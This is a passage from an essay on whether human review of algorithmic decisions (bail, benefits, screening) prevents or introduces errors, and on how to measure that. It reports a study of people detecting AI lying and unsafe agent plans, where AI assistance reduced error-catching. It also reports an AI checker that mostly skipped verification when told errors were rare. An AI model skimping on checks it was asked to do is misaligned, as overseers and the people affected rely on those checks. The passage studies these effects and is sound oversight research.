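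In the invented example, reviewers catch 200 errors and introduce 100. Leaving aside the cost of reviewing, the harm prevented equals the harm added if an introduced error does twice as much harm as a caught error would have done. If every error does $500 of harm, reviewers prevent a net $50,000 of harm in 10,000 cases, so review is worth paying for only if it costs less than $5 a case.

The weights matter most when all the overrides go in one direction. Suppose reviewers override only decisions to stop a benefit. Every error they catch is then a benefit the algorithm would have wrongly stopped, and every error they introduce is a payment to someone who doesn't qualify. An agency that thinks wrongly stopping a benefit is worse than wrongly paying one will value these reviewers more than a plain count of errors would suggest. If reviewers override equally often in both directions, and are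 right equally often in each, the weights can't change whether the overrides do more good than harm.

The result also depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Suppose every disagreement led to an override. If the AI got 50 of 1,000 ratings wrong, the experts would catch 22 errors and introduce 95. They would catch more errors than they introduced only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

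### Why the two bail studies disagree

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge, while their rates of mistaken release mostly did not differ significantly. In a mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

This is partly because the studies treat a harsh algorithm differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted its needless cash bail recommendations as errors, while Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in harshness by comparing the algorithm with each judge at the same release rate.

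The difference in method matters much more in Dane County, where the algorithm was a lot harsher than the judge:

| Per 1,000 cases | Dane County, judge saw the recommendation | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended release | 647 | 845 |
| Judge released | 744 | about 830 |
| Judge released against the recommendation | 171 | about 84 |
| Judge was stricter than the recommendation | 74 | about 101 |

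If the Dane County algorithm had recommended release (a signature bond) for as many people as the judge released, it would have avoided many of its needless cash bail recommendations, and the judge's advantage might have disappeared.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges and the algorithm released almost the same share of defendants, so harshness can't explain why the judges did worse. If we take the recommendations as they stood, the study's averages imply that the judges made about 45 more errors per 1,000 cases than the algorithm, which is close to the difference of about 40 at equal release rates.

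But this figure depends on an estimate of how detained people would have behaved, which Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid making. The city's results look quite different without it. People whom judges released against the recommendation had a misconduct rate of about 29%, which was 14.8 percentage points higher than the rate for people released in line with it. Of the 84 people per 1,000 released against the recommendation, about 60 therefore committed no misconduct and about 25 did. By the Dane County definition, the judges caught about 60 errors and introduced about 25.

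Nobody knows how the 101 people whom judges detained against the recommendation would have behaved. If all of them would have committed misconduct, the judges caught another 101 errors, and if none would have, they introduced 101. Overall, review could have had any effect between adding about 65 errors per 1,000 cases and preventing about 135. The Dane County method would therefore not show whether review in the city increased or reduced errors. Angelova and colleagues reached their negative result by comparing judges with different release rates, and that comparison implies that only about 9% of the 101 would have committed misconduct.

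The places also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the method:

- **The decision.** Dane County's study counts cash bail as the strict decision even if the person pays and goes home. The city's study counts anyone who got out before trial as released, and 37% of those people had been given a monetary condition at their first hearing.
- **The judges.** One man heard most of the Dane County cases. About 10% of the city's 62 judges beat the algorithm, so it would not be very surprising if he was simply a good judge.
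- **The information.** The city's judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, so they had little information that wasn't on paper.
- **The algorithm.** The city had developed its own tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times.

A court's view of the harms could also affect which result it finds more persuasive. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 acts of misconduct a year, saving society $2.8 million, or roughly $9,000 per act. They also estimate that releasing another 1,950 people a year would recover $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or roughly $30,000 per person. By these estimates, detaining someone costs about three times as much as an act of misconduct.

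If needless cash bail were also three times as bad as a mistaken release, the Dane County data would favour the judge on every type of misconduct, since the highest weight required for that is 1.78. But Angelova and colleagues deliberately used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, which makes detention look relatively worse. Cash bail also does less harm than detention if the person can pay. If half the people given cash bail paid it and suffered no other harm, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, and the results for missed court dates and new crime would be inconclusive again.

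### What using both measures would settle

Researchers could apply both measures to the same data. In Dane County, they would make the algorithm more lenient until it released as many people as the judge, then check whether he still made fewer errors. If he didn't, the county could get the same benefit by changing the algorithm's cutoff, without paying anyone to review its recommendations. If he did, he must have been better at choosing whom to release.

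The interim data from Dane County are public, so anyone could try this. But the outcomes are still missing for people who got cash bail, and a court with essentially one judge lacks the variation in release rates needed to estimate them. The result might be a range too wide to be useful.

Individual records from the mid-Atlantic city would allow much better bounds than the rough ones above. They could also show whether overrides that released people prevented errors while overrides that detained people added some. If so, the court could keep the first kind and restrict the second.

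Using both measures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the treatment of harshness, but not whether the rest comes from the judges, the algorithms or the information they had.

An institution that would otherwise follow its algorithm's outputs unchanged should use the Dane County measure, because people would have suffered from the excess harshness. But if it can change the algorithm's cutoff, it should also make the comparison at equal release rates. Otherwise it may credit its reviewers with a benefit it could have gotten by changing the cutoff alone.

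### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer in every case, so they can see how reviewers treat both right and wrong outputs. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) randomised review itself. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had done in a maths test. For each of 20 teenagers, participants saw nine facts and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers matched the sources so that their recommendations were almost identical.

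The study randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the recommendation unchanged. The other 184 could adjust it and did so 63% of the time. Review made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles without adjustment and 18.0 with it, a statistically significant difference.

Participants were also less likely to adjust the recommendations that most needed it. They changed 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the small ones.

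This is less bad than it sounds, because participants had the same nine facts as the model and received no feedback. Most large errors occurred when a teenager had done much better or worse than their profile suggested, which nobody could have known from the profile. Sele and Chugunova write on the Oxford Business Law Blog that the effect of review probably depends on the reviewer's expertise and information, and on how reliable the algorithm is.

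A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), examined how AI assistance affects people's ability to catch an AI's mistakes. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Sampura Research led the work, with one co-author each from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute.

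Some people answered without help. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. In a third condition, Google's Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in answers where its confidence was high. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's. But with Sonnet's suggestions, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the questions it got right.

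Suppose an institution always replaced the AI's answer with the group's. The accuracy rates then imply these results:

| Per 100 questions | Caught errors | Introduced errors | Net errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking Sonnet, no help | 12.7 | 15.5 | −2.8 |
| Checking Sonnet, with its suggestions | 7.1 | 10.7 | −3.6 |
| Checking Gemini, no help | 13.2 | 14.2 | −1.0 |
| Checking Gemini, with its partial answers | 8.0 | 6.9 | +1.1 |

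With help from either model, people caught about 40% fewer of its errors. They also introduced fewer, which with Gemini turned a small net loss into a small net gain. An institution that looked only at the capture rate would reject Gemini's help, but if it looked only at overall accuracy, it would not notice that its reviewers had become much worse at catching mistakes, which could be dangerous if the missed errors are the serious ones. People recognised that an agent's detailed plan was unsafe 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's and 84.9% with Gemini's.

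People may have missed errors because they trusted the AI's top answer, even when they couldn't tell which one it was. On the questions about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three suggestions was right, people who chose one of the three picked the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini left people little to do. On one set of questions, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

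The study has important limitations. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They counted the errors the AI made when answering alone, but people did not always see those same answers. They also chose questions that AI often got wrong. A more accurate AI would give reviewers fewer errors to catch and more right answers to change to wrong ones.

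The institution would benefit from knowing which overrides to trust. Always choosing the right answer when either Sonnet or the unassisted group had it would give a score of 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using whichever source was better overall.

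Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not solve the problem. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes experiments in which misleading AI advice cut non-experts' accuracy on an art task from 51% to 34%, and professionals' accuracy on a dermatology task from 51% to 44%. On the art task, people who coped best with misleading advice tended to be less accurate when the advice was right. The link was weaker in dermatology, perhaps because expertise helps people tell good advice from bad.

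Professionals can also trust algorithms too much. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* summarises a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. Staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. Staff who override a tool this rarely can neither introduce nor remove many errors.

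### Where reviewers do better

Some reviewers are good at the job despite these averages. Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city and another to imitate the weaker ones, using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they made good use of facts the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the court would have done better to replace them with the model.

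Reviewers seem most useful when they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. Hotline workers in Allegheny County could see the correct facts behind the faulty risk scores, and the car-parts merchants had more information about new products than their algorithm did. By contrast, participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had no information beyond what the model used.

Extra information doesn't guarantee that reviewers will remove more errors than they introduce, though, as the weaker judges show. People also shouldn't necessarily get the hardest cases, since human underwriters in the car-loan experiment did worst on complex loans.

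Angelova and colleagues also cite mixed evidence from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. Doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication, possibly because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

An institution with a few skilled reviewers could give them more cases, or let only their overrides take effect. But it would first have to identify them. The mid-Atlantic court's figures for individual judges were too imprecise to do this, and many agencies have even fewer cases per reviewer.

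### Purposes that an error count leaves out

Some people would keep human review even if it added errors. Sele and Chugunova's participants were generally positive about algorithms, but they still wanted a person involved in important decisions, with an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Being able to adjust the recommendations also made participants 7 percentage points more likely to choose the model over another person. If staff would otherwise refuse to use an accurate algorithm, letting them override it might reduce errors overall, even if most of their overrides are bad. The experiment couldn't test this because the model and the other person were equally accurate.

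Accountability is another reason to leave the decision with a judge. Kosuke Imai, who worked on the Dane County study with Ben-Michael and colleagues, said in a 2025 talk that "we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable". A defendant can appeal against a judge's reasoning, and voters or a senior court may be able to remove a judge who keeps making bad decisions.

However, an algorithm can weaken accountability even when a person makes the final decision. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges, though still formally responsible, felt safer releasing someone when they could share the blame with the algorithm.

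People may also value the chance to tell their side of the story to someone who can change the decision, but human review doesn't always give them that chance. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants appeared by video from the jail at hearings that generally lasted less than five minutes. The judge had usually decided already and typically asked them no questions. A court that keeps human review so that defendants can be heard should check whether its judges listen to them before deciding.

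## Can rare serious errors be measured at a bearable cost?

The errors that institutions most want to prevent are often too rare to study easily. Suppose an algorithm wrongly cuts off someone's only income in 0.05% of cases, and reviewers stop half of these errors. In an office that makes 5,000 decisions a year, the algorithm would make two or three such errors annually. Even if the office sent a random half of its cases to review for ten years, it probably couldn't distinguish the benefit of review from chance.

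### How many cases a lottery needs

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two error rates:

cases per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ is the error rate without review and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from two conventions, accepting a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% *power*).

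Each group needs about 9,400 cases if review halves an error rate of 0.5%, and about 94,000 if it halves a rate of 0.05%. In the invented example, where review reduces the error rate from 3.2% to 2.2%, each group needs about 4,100.

As Naqvi and colleagues explain, the conventions treat a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect. An institution deciding whether to drop a safeguard may well consider a missed effect more serious. Raising the power to 90% takes a third more cases.

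Detecting an effect also takes far fewer cases than measuring it precisely. A study with 9,400 cases in each group would typically show only that review prevents between 15% and 85% of errors.

A trial that is too small can mislead even when it finds a statistically significant benefit. If human review truly cuts the rate of serious errors from 0.5% to 0.25%, a trial with 2,500 cases in each group has only about 30% power to detect the fall. The observed fall would have to be at least 0.34 percentage points to be significant, so any significant fall would overstate the benefit by a third or more.

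Randomising whole reviewers or days instead of cases can make the required sample much larger, because decisions by the same reviewer tend to resemble one another and each additional one provides less information. Naqvi and colleagues multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of cases per reviewer and the ICC (intraclass correlation coefficient) measures the resemblance. With 200 cases per reviewer and an ICC of only 0.01, the sample roughly triples.

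The other is to count harms instead of errors. In the earlier example of waiting for outcomes, review reduced recorded harms from 380 to 355 per 10,000 cases. Detecting that reduction takes about 89,000 cases per group, even though 4,100 would be enough to detect the fall in errors that caused it.

### Extra errors in the unreviewed group

A lottery also has a cost in wrong decisions that review would have prevented. Let *p* be the error rate without review and *c* the share of errors that review prevents, after subtracting the ones it introduces. The rate with review is then (1 − *c*)*p*. When errors are rare, 1 − *p* is almost 1, and the formula simplifies to

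cases per group ≈ 7.85(2 − *c*) / (*c*²*p*).

Each unreviewed case carries an extra risk of *cp*. Multiplying the two gives

expected extra errors ≈ 7.85(2 − *c*) / *c*.

The error rate *p* cancels out. A rarer error needs a bigger trial, but each case in that trial is less likely to go wrong by the same factor.

| Share of errors review prevents | Extra errors | Errors in both groups together | Cases per group if the rate is 0.05% |
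|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 13 | 22 | 35,000 |
| 50% | 24 | 71 | 94,000 |
| 25% | 55 | 385 | 440,000 |
| 10% | 149 | 2,830 | 3 million |

Measuring the effect of review causes the fewest extra errors where review works best, and many more where it barely helps. Whether even 24 extra errors are acceptable depends on what happens to the people affected.

The third column can be used to plan a study when the error rate is unknown. Medical researchers often run a trial until a set number of events has occurred, however many patients that takes. *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* explains that the required number depends on the size of the effect, the split between groups and the chosen statistical error levels, but not on how common the event is. An institution that expects review to halve errors could therefore stop at about 71 errors, though it would not know in advance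 how long that would take.

Stopping early can limit the harm, but researchers need to set the rules in advance. Testing the data five times at the usual 5% level gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, so early tests need a stricter threshold. Rare errors also take many cases to detect, so warnings come late. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, Lång and colleagues planned to check after 80,000 women, four-fifths of the planned total, whether AI-supported reading had cut cancer detection from the usual 5 per 1,000 to 3. If it had, they could halt the trial, but radiologists would already have missed about 80 extra cancers. The researchers therefore also watched the overall recall rate throughout, since a drop could have been an earlier sign of trouble.

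### What pairing saves

Most cases in a lottery reveal nothing about review, because the reviewer would have agreed with the algorithm anyway. If experts can establish the right answer whatever the decision was, the institution can review every case and verify only the overrides. The number it needs is roughly

overrides to verify ≈ 7.85 × (all overrides / net errors prevented)².

In the invented example, this is 7.85 × (300 / 100)², or about 70 overrides, which would take about 2,300 cases to collect. The lottery needs 8,200 cases across its two groups, and someone has to establish the right answer in every one.

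The number of overrides to verify rises quickly when reviewers introduce almost as many errors as they catch. If 160 of the 300 overrides caught errors and 140 introduced them, the institution would have to verify about 1,800 overrides, drawn from about 59,000 cases.

Pairing also requires many cases when errors are rare. Suppose serious errors occur in 0.05% of cases, and reviewers catch 70% of them but introduce serious errors in another 0.01% of cases. About 25 verified overrides would be enough, but collecting them would take 56,000 reviewed cases. A lottery would take 188,000, but even 56,000 is 11 years' work for an office with 5,000 cases a year.

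Pairing assumes that review changes nothing when the reviewer agrees with the algorithm. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* calls the equivalent assumption about medical tests "rather safe", because two tests with the same result should lead to the same treatment. The assumption is less safe for human review, because if claimants wait three weeks for a reviewer who then approves the algorithm's output, the delay may harm them, and a comparison of overrides wouldn't detect that harm.

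When the institution can't establish the right answer from the file, it can limit the lottery to the overrides and let chance decide which take effect. In one example in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011), randomising only patients whose two tests disagreed was nearly four times as efficient as a conventional trial. In the invented example, about 70 overrides would again be enough if each wrong decision eventually came to light. Blocking half of them would add about 11 errors, compared with 41 in the full lottery.

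Real outcomes depend on much more than one decision, which raises the number of cases needed. In *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025) plan such a trial for two tests of blocked fallopian tubes, with live births as the outcome. To detect a rise in the success rate from 48% to 58%, they need 780 women whose tests disagree, which means testing 9,286. Because guesses about success rates are often wrong, they propose adjusting the trial's size partway through, based on the overall success rate and without looking at which group did better.

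A small pilot study gives a poor estimate of an effect's size. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* compares AI models' diagnoses of the same patients. After a 30-case pilot, its researchers planned for at least 156 cases, assuming a gap of 18 percentage points between two models. But the pilot disagreements they report, seven favouring one model and four favouring the other, imply a gap of only ten points, which would take about 440 cases to detect.

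### When the checks find nothing

An institution deciding whether to stop reviewing some kind of case may only need to know that errors there are rare enough. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 / *q*. So if experts find no errors in *n* cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 / *n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. Ruling out a rate of 0.05% takes 6,000 checks with no errors.

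An algorithm can meet the required error rate and still fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.01%, a fifth of the maximum allowed, 6,000 checks still have a 45% chance of finding at least one error. If they find one, the institution would need about 9,500 checks in total to support the same claim.

The rule also assumes that the experts would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before being reassured by a count of zero. If experts notice only half of all errors, 6,000 checks that find none rule out error rates above 0.1%, not 0.05%. And if only 300 of the 6,000 cases involved disabled claimants, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 1%.

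*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the rule to work out when people can stop checking AI-written drafts. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and showing that the rate is lower takes 352 clean drafts. An institution needs more evidence before it can safely stop checking if errors are more serious. If an error wasted 1,000 hours, the same model would put the threshold at about 0.008%, and it would take about 36,000 clean drafts to justify stopping.

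### Checking risky cases more often

Experts find more errors in the same time if they check suspicious cases more often than ordinary ones. The analyst then has to weight each checked case by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Stripe did with the blocked payments it let through.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this at Amazon on 342,035 decisions by a classifier that was wrong 0.44% of the time. A random sample of 500 would contain about two errors. They divided the cases into groups and used the classifier's scores to choose which cases to check within each group. With 500 checks, their estimate was about as accurate as one from 3,200 random checks. But on a small breast-cancer dataset, choosing cases by score alone did slightly worse than choosing at random, because the scores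 did not predict the errors well.

It is easy to overdo this. Return to the 9,700 outputs that reviewers let stand in the invented example, and suppose that a risk score picks out 1,000 of them that contain 90 of the 120 missed errors. Experts have time for 485 checks:

| How the checks are divided | Errors found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 47 |
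| 175 risky cases, 310 others | 17 | 35 |
| 385 risky cases, 100 others | 35 | 52 |

The last plan finds the most errors but gives the least accurate estimate. Each of the 100 ordinary cases in the sample represents 87 cases, so the estimate is too low if none contains an error and rises by 87 if one does. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in tests of language models. Where the sampling covered failures poorly, weighted estimates were far below the true count, or far above it when a single rare failure appeared in the sample.

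The last plan is best for fixing as many errors as possible, and the second is best for finding out how many there are. Under either plan, an institution should not judge risk by the algorithm's confidence alone, since reviewers may be especially likely to accept mistakes the algorithm made with high confidence.

### Near misses and pooled data

When serious errors are too rare to count, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, suggest using a combined outcome that includes more common events. An institution could count minor errors along with serious ones, or count near misses, such as a wrongful eviction notice withdrawn in time.

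Review may reduce common errors but not rare ones. Suppose 1% of decisions contain a minor error and 0.05% a serious one, and reviewers halve the minor errors but miss every serious one. Total errors fall by 48%. A trial with 5,000 cases in each group would probably detect this drop and give the institution false confidence about the errors it cares about most.

Medicine has a similar problem. Lång and colleagues note that tomosynthesis finds more cancers than ordinary mammograms, but that nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces the number of cancers that appear between screenings.

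Counts of near misses that reviewers report are even harder to interpret, because they rise both when the algorithm gets worse and when reviewers get better at catching its mistakes.

Hickey and colleagues also suggest pooling data with other centres. Twenty agencies contributing 9,400 cases each could run the trial that needs 188,000. They would have to use the same algorithm, or at least similar ones, and agree on what counts as a serious error. Each should run its own lottery, so that reviewed cases are compared only with unreviewed cases from the same agency.

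Some agencies will record no serious errors, but their data should still count. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* proposes testing how much a pooled result would change if each group with no recorded cases had actually had up to three, a limit taken from the rule of three.

### What the work costs

Expert time is probably the biggest expense in a benefits office, because finding the right answer means investigating the claim again. State staff who audit American unemployment benefits verify the claimant's wages, reason for being unemployed, availability and efforts to find work, according to OMB.report's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*. An older federal notice republished by vLex gives an average of about ten hours per response.

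Food-benefit reviews are somewhat quicker. PolicyRisk's *USDA Seeks Input on SNAP Quality Review Worksheet* summarises a 2026 notice that estimates 8.48 hours of state staff time per review, or about 391,000 hours a year. A 2021 filing on OMB.report lists 3.15 hours for checking a refusal or termination. The filing counts only half of the staff's wages, so the full wage cost was about $110 per case.

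Other checks are faster. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, and Lijo cites 109 minutes as the time an expert needs to review AI output in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. These figures give the following totals in hours:

| Type of check | 70 overrides | 6,000 clean checks | Lottery with 8,200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of a mammogram | 1.4 | 120 | 160 |
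| AI-written professional work | 130 | 11,000 | 15,000 |
| Refused food benefits | 220 | 19,000 | 26,000 |
| Paid food benefits | 590 | 51,000 | 70,000 |
| Unemployment benefits | 710 | 61,000 | 83,000 |

For paid food benefits, one person would need about four months to verify 70 overrides and about 40 years to verify the lottery's cases. The mammogram figures are lower than a full study would require, because another reading can't settle whether a woman has cancer.

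AI could do some of this checking cheaply. Lijo ran 540 AI sessions for $9.27 at list prices, and in many of them a model checked financial briefs. When the model could look up every figure, it caught every planted error. But when Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error, when in fact 30% did, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs still had a wrong figure. An institution could use such a model to pick cases for its experts, but it should also have them check a random sample of the cases the model passes.

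The other costs are harder to put in figures:

- **Record linkage.** Lång and colleagues had a preliminary count of cancers eight days after matching their data to the cancer registry. But making up for the registry's backlog took a manual check of 1,678 files.
- **Delay.** An office with 5,000 cases a year would need about 20 months to put 8,200 through a lottery, plus any time spent waiting for outcomes.
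- **Legal review.** Sweden's ethics authority let MASAI proceed without written consent, and only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out. Collecting signatures from all of them would have cost much more and probably lost more participants.
- **Engineering.** MASAI's staff adapted the hospital's image archive to randomise examinations automatically and sort them into separate lists for one or two readers. The software failed to score 0.8% of examinations in the AI group, so the trial also needed a fallback procedure. Assigning radiologists was simpler, since each rolled a die before a reading session.

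### Small agencies, hospitals and large platforms

A small agency should usually verify its overrides and a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. If it makes 5,000 decisions a year and overrides 3% of them, it will have 70 overrides within six months. It can't measure rare errors well by itself. The US Department of Labor requires the ten smallest states to audit 360 paid unemployment claims a year. At ten hours each, those audits take about two full-time investigators. Even if all 360 claims were correct, the error rate could still be 0.8%. To measure rarer errors, the agency needs to pool its data with other agencies, and it should record outputs and overrides in the same format as they do.

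A hospital network has more cases, quick readings and access to disease registries, so parallel readings suit it well. It can also concentrate its checks on the examinations that the software rates most suspicious. In MASAI's AI group, the 1.2% rated highest contained 55.7% of the cancers found at screening. Measuring a change in cancers that appear later requires a randomized comparison of about 100,000 women, so several hospitals will usually have to work together.

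A large online platform may handle 188,000 cases in a day, enough to run a lottery even for errors that occur once in 2,000 decisions, but it can't afford to have experts verify every case. The lottery works best where errors come to light without expert checks, as when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment. Elsewhere, the platform can check risky cases more often. With that much data, it could run a trial long enough to detect a 1% reduction in errors from review, but by then the unreviewed group would have had about 1,600 extra errors. The platform should decide beforehand how small a benefit is worth detecting.

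## May human review be withheld at random?

Few people would object if a retailer chose at random which discounts a manager checks. But when the decision concerns bail or someone's only income, people in the unreviewed group lose a safeguard so that the institution can learn how many errors review prevents. There are serious objections to this, and in some places it would be illegal.

### The case against a lottery

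Some people value review for reasons other than accuracy. They think the state owes anyone whose liberty or income is at stake the attention of a person who can understand their circumstances and answer for the decision. Green doubts that reviewers catch many errors, but still accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Nobody would deny court hearings to half of all defendants to find out whether hearings prevent wrongful convictions, and few people would want to abolish hearings if they turned out not to. If review is a right in the same way, an experiment that counts errors can't show that it is dispensable.

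The people affected also haven't agreed to take part. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial and still get the usual treatment, but someone who needs unemployment benefit can't get it anywhere else. Asking for consent would meet this objection, but people with complicated claims or bad experiences of the agency might refuse more often, and researchers would then learn little about them.

If review works, withholding it will harm some people in the unreviewed group, and the agency knows this in advance. If review halves errors, a trial big enough to detect that effect would cause about 24 extra errors. Nobody can identify the people affected beforehand, but that doesn't reduce the harm to them. They also get little in return, because any improvement will probably come too late for their own claims.

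Withholding review at random also raises a concern about equal treatment. Of two claimants with identical files, one might get a reviewer only because her case number is even. An official who has to explain the difference can't point to anything about either claim. The lottery gives both the same chance of going without review, but one may have more to lose. If the algorithm wrongly stops a payment for a month, a claimant with savings can get by, while one without savings may lose her home.

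### The experimenters' replies

Medical researchers justify randomised trials by *equipoise*, or uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Experimenters can argue that human review often meets this condition, since it seems to have made decisions worse in both the mid-Atlantic bail study and Sele and Chugunova's experiment. If nobody knows whether review helps, the group that gets it may fare worse than the group that doesn't.

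Uncertainty about whether review helps is a good answer to the objection about harm only if it applies to the review in question. An agency whose reviewers have information that the algorithm lacks, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did, can't plausibly claim not to know whether they help. An agency might also be unsure about the total number of errors but fairly sure about the worst ones, if its reviewers make many small mistakes but reliably prevent evictions. Uncertainty also doesn't address the view that the state owes people a review whatever its effect on errors.

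Experimenters also point out that agencies already ration review. If staff can check only 3,000 of 10,000 claims, the other 7,000 won't be reviewed, and a lottery is at least as fair as taking claims in order of arrival. Greiner, who worked on the Dane County trial, relied on a similar argument in a 2012 study with Pattanayak. A student legal-aid clinic at Harvard used a lottery to choose which people appealing over unemployment benefits to offer representation. The offers had no significant effect on people's chances of winning, and they delayed the decisions.

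Scarcity justifies assigning the available reviews by lottery, but it doesn't justify leaving reviewers idle to create a larger comparison group, or taking review away from the claims that need it most. The agency could review all of the riskiest 1,000 claims and assign the other 2,000 reviews by lottery among the next 4,000. The result would then apply only to those 4,000 claims.

The experimenters' last reply is that never testing review can also do harm. Suppose an agency handles the 10,000 cases of the invented example every year. If review prevents 100 errors a year, leaving half the cases unreviewed for one year would add 50 errors. If review instead adds 100 errors a year, continuing it untested would cause those errors every year until somebody noticed.

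This argument holds only if the agency would act on the result. Dane County, for example, ended its trial without waiting for the results. An agency that would keep its reviewers whatever the evidence showed should not expose anyone to the risk, so any agency planning a trial should say beforehand what result would change its policy.

Green's proposal would avoid much of this problem by requiring an agency to publish evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win public approval, before using the algorithm. Much of the testing would then have to happen in laboratories or on old cases, which puts no claimants at risk, but reviewers may behave differently when the decisions are real.

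### Do people object to experiments in themselves?

There is some evidence that the public is hostile to randomisation itself. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director tries to reduce infections by either printing safety precautions on doctors' badges or hanging them on posters. Participants mostly accepted either measure when it applied to every patient, but were more likely to object when the director assigned patients to one or the other at random to see which worked better.

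Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that the averages could be misleading. Suppose half the participants rate the badges 5 and the posters 3, and the other half do the opposite. Each measure then averages 4. If everyone rates the experiment as highly as the measure they like less, the experiment averages 3, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself.

Heck and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 participants, people often disapproved of an experiment even when they approved of both policies in it. The dispute continued with a paper by Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023), *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*.

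Whoever is right, experimenters can't use this research to dismiss objections to withholding review, because many people, like Sele and Chugunova's participants, already want a person involved in important decisions. Opposing the trial because half the claimants get no reviewer is consistent, since it is an objection to one of the policies. The research is more relevant to a trial of two kinds of review. Even if claimants would accept either kind, the agency should be ready for complaints about choosing between them at random.

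### European and British law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

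A benefits agency that wants to leave a group of cases unreviewed will therefore usually need a law that authorises automated decisions. It can't avoid this by having someone approve the output without checking it. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

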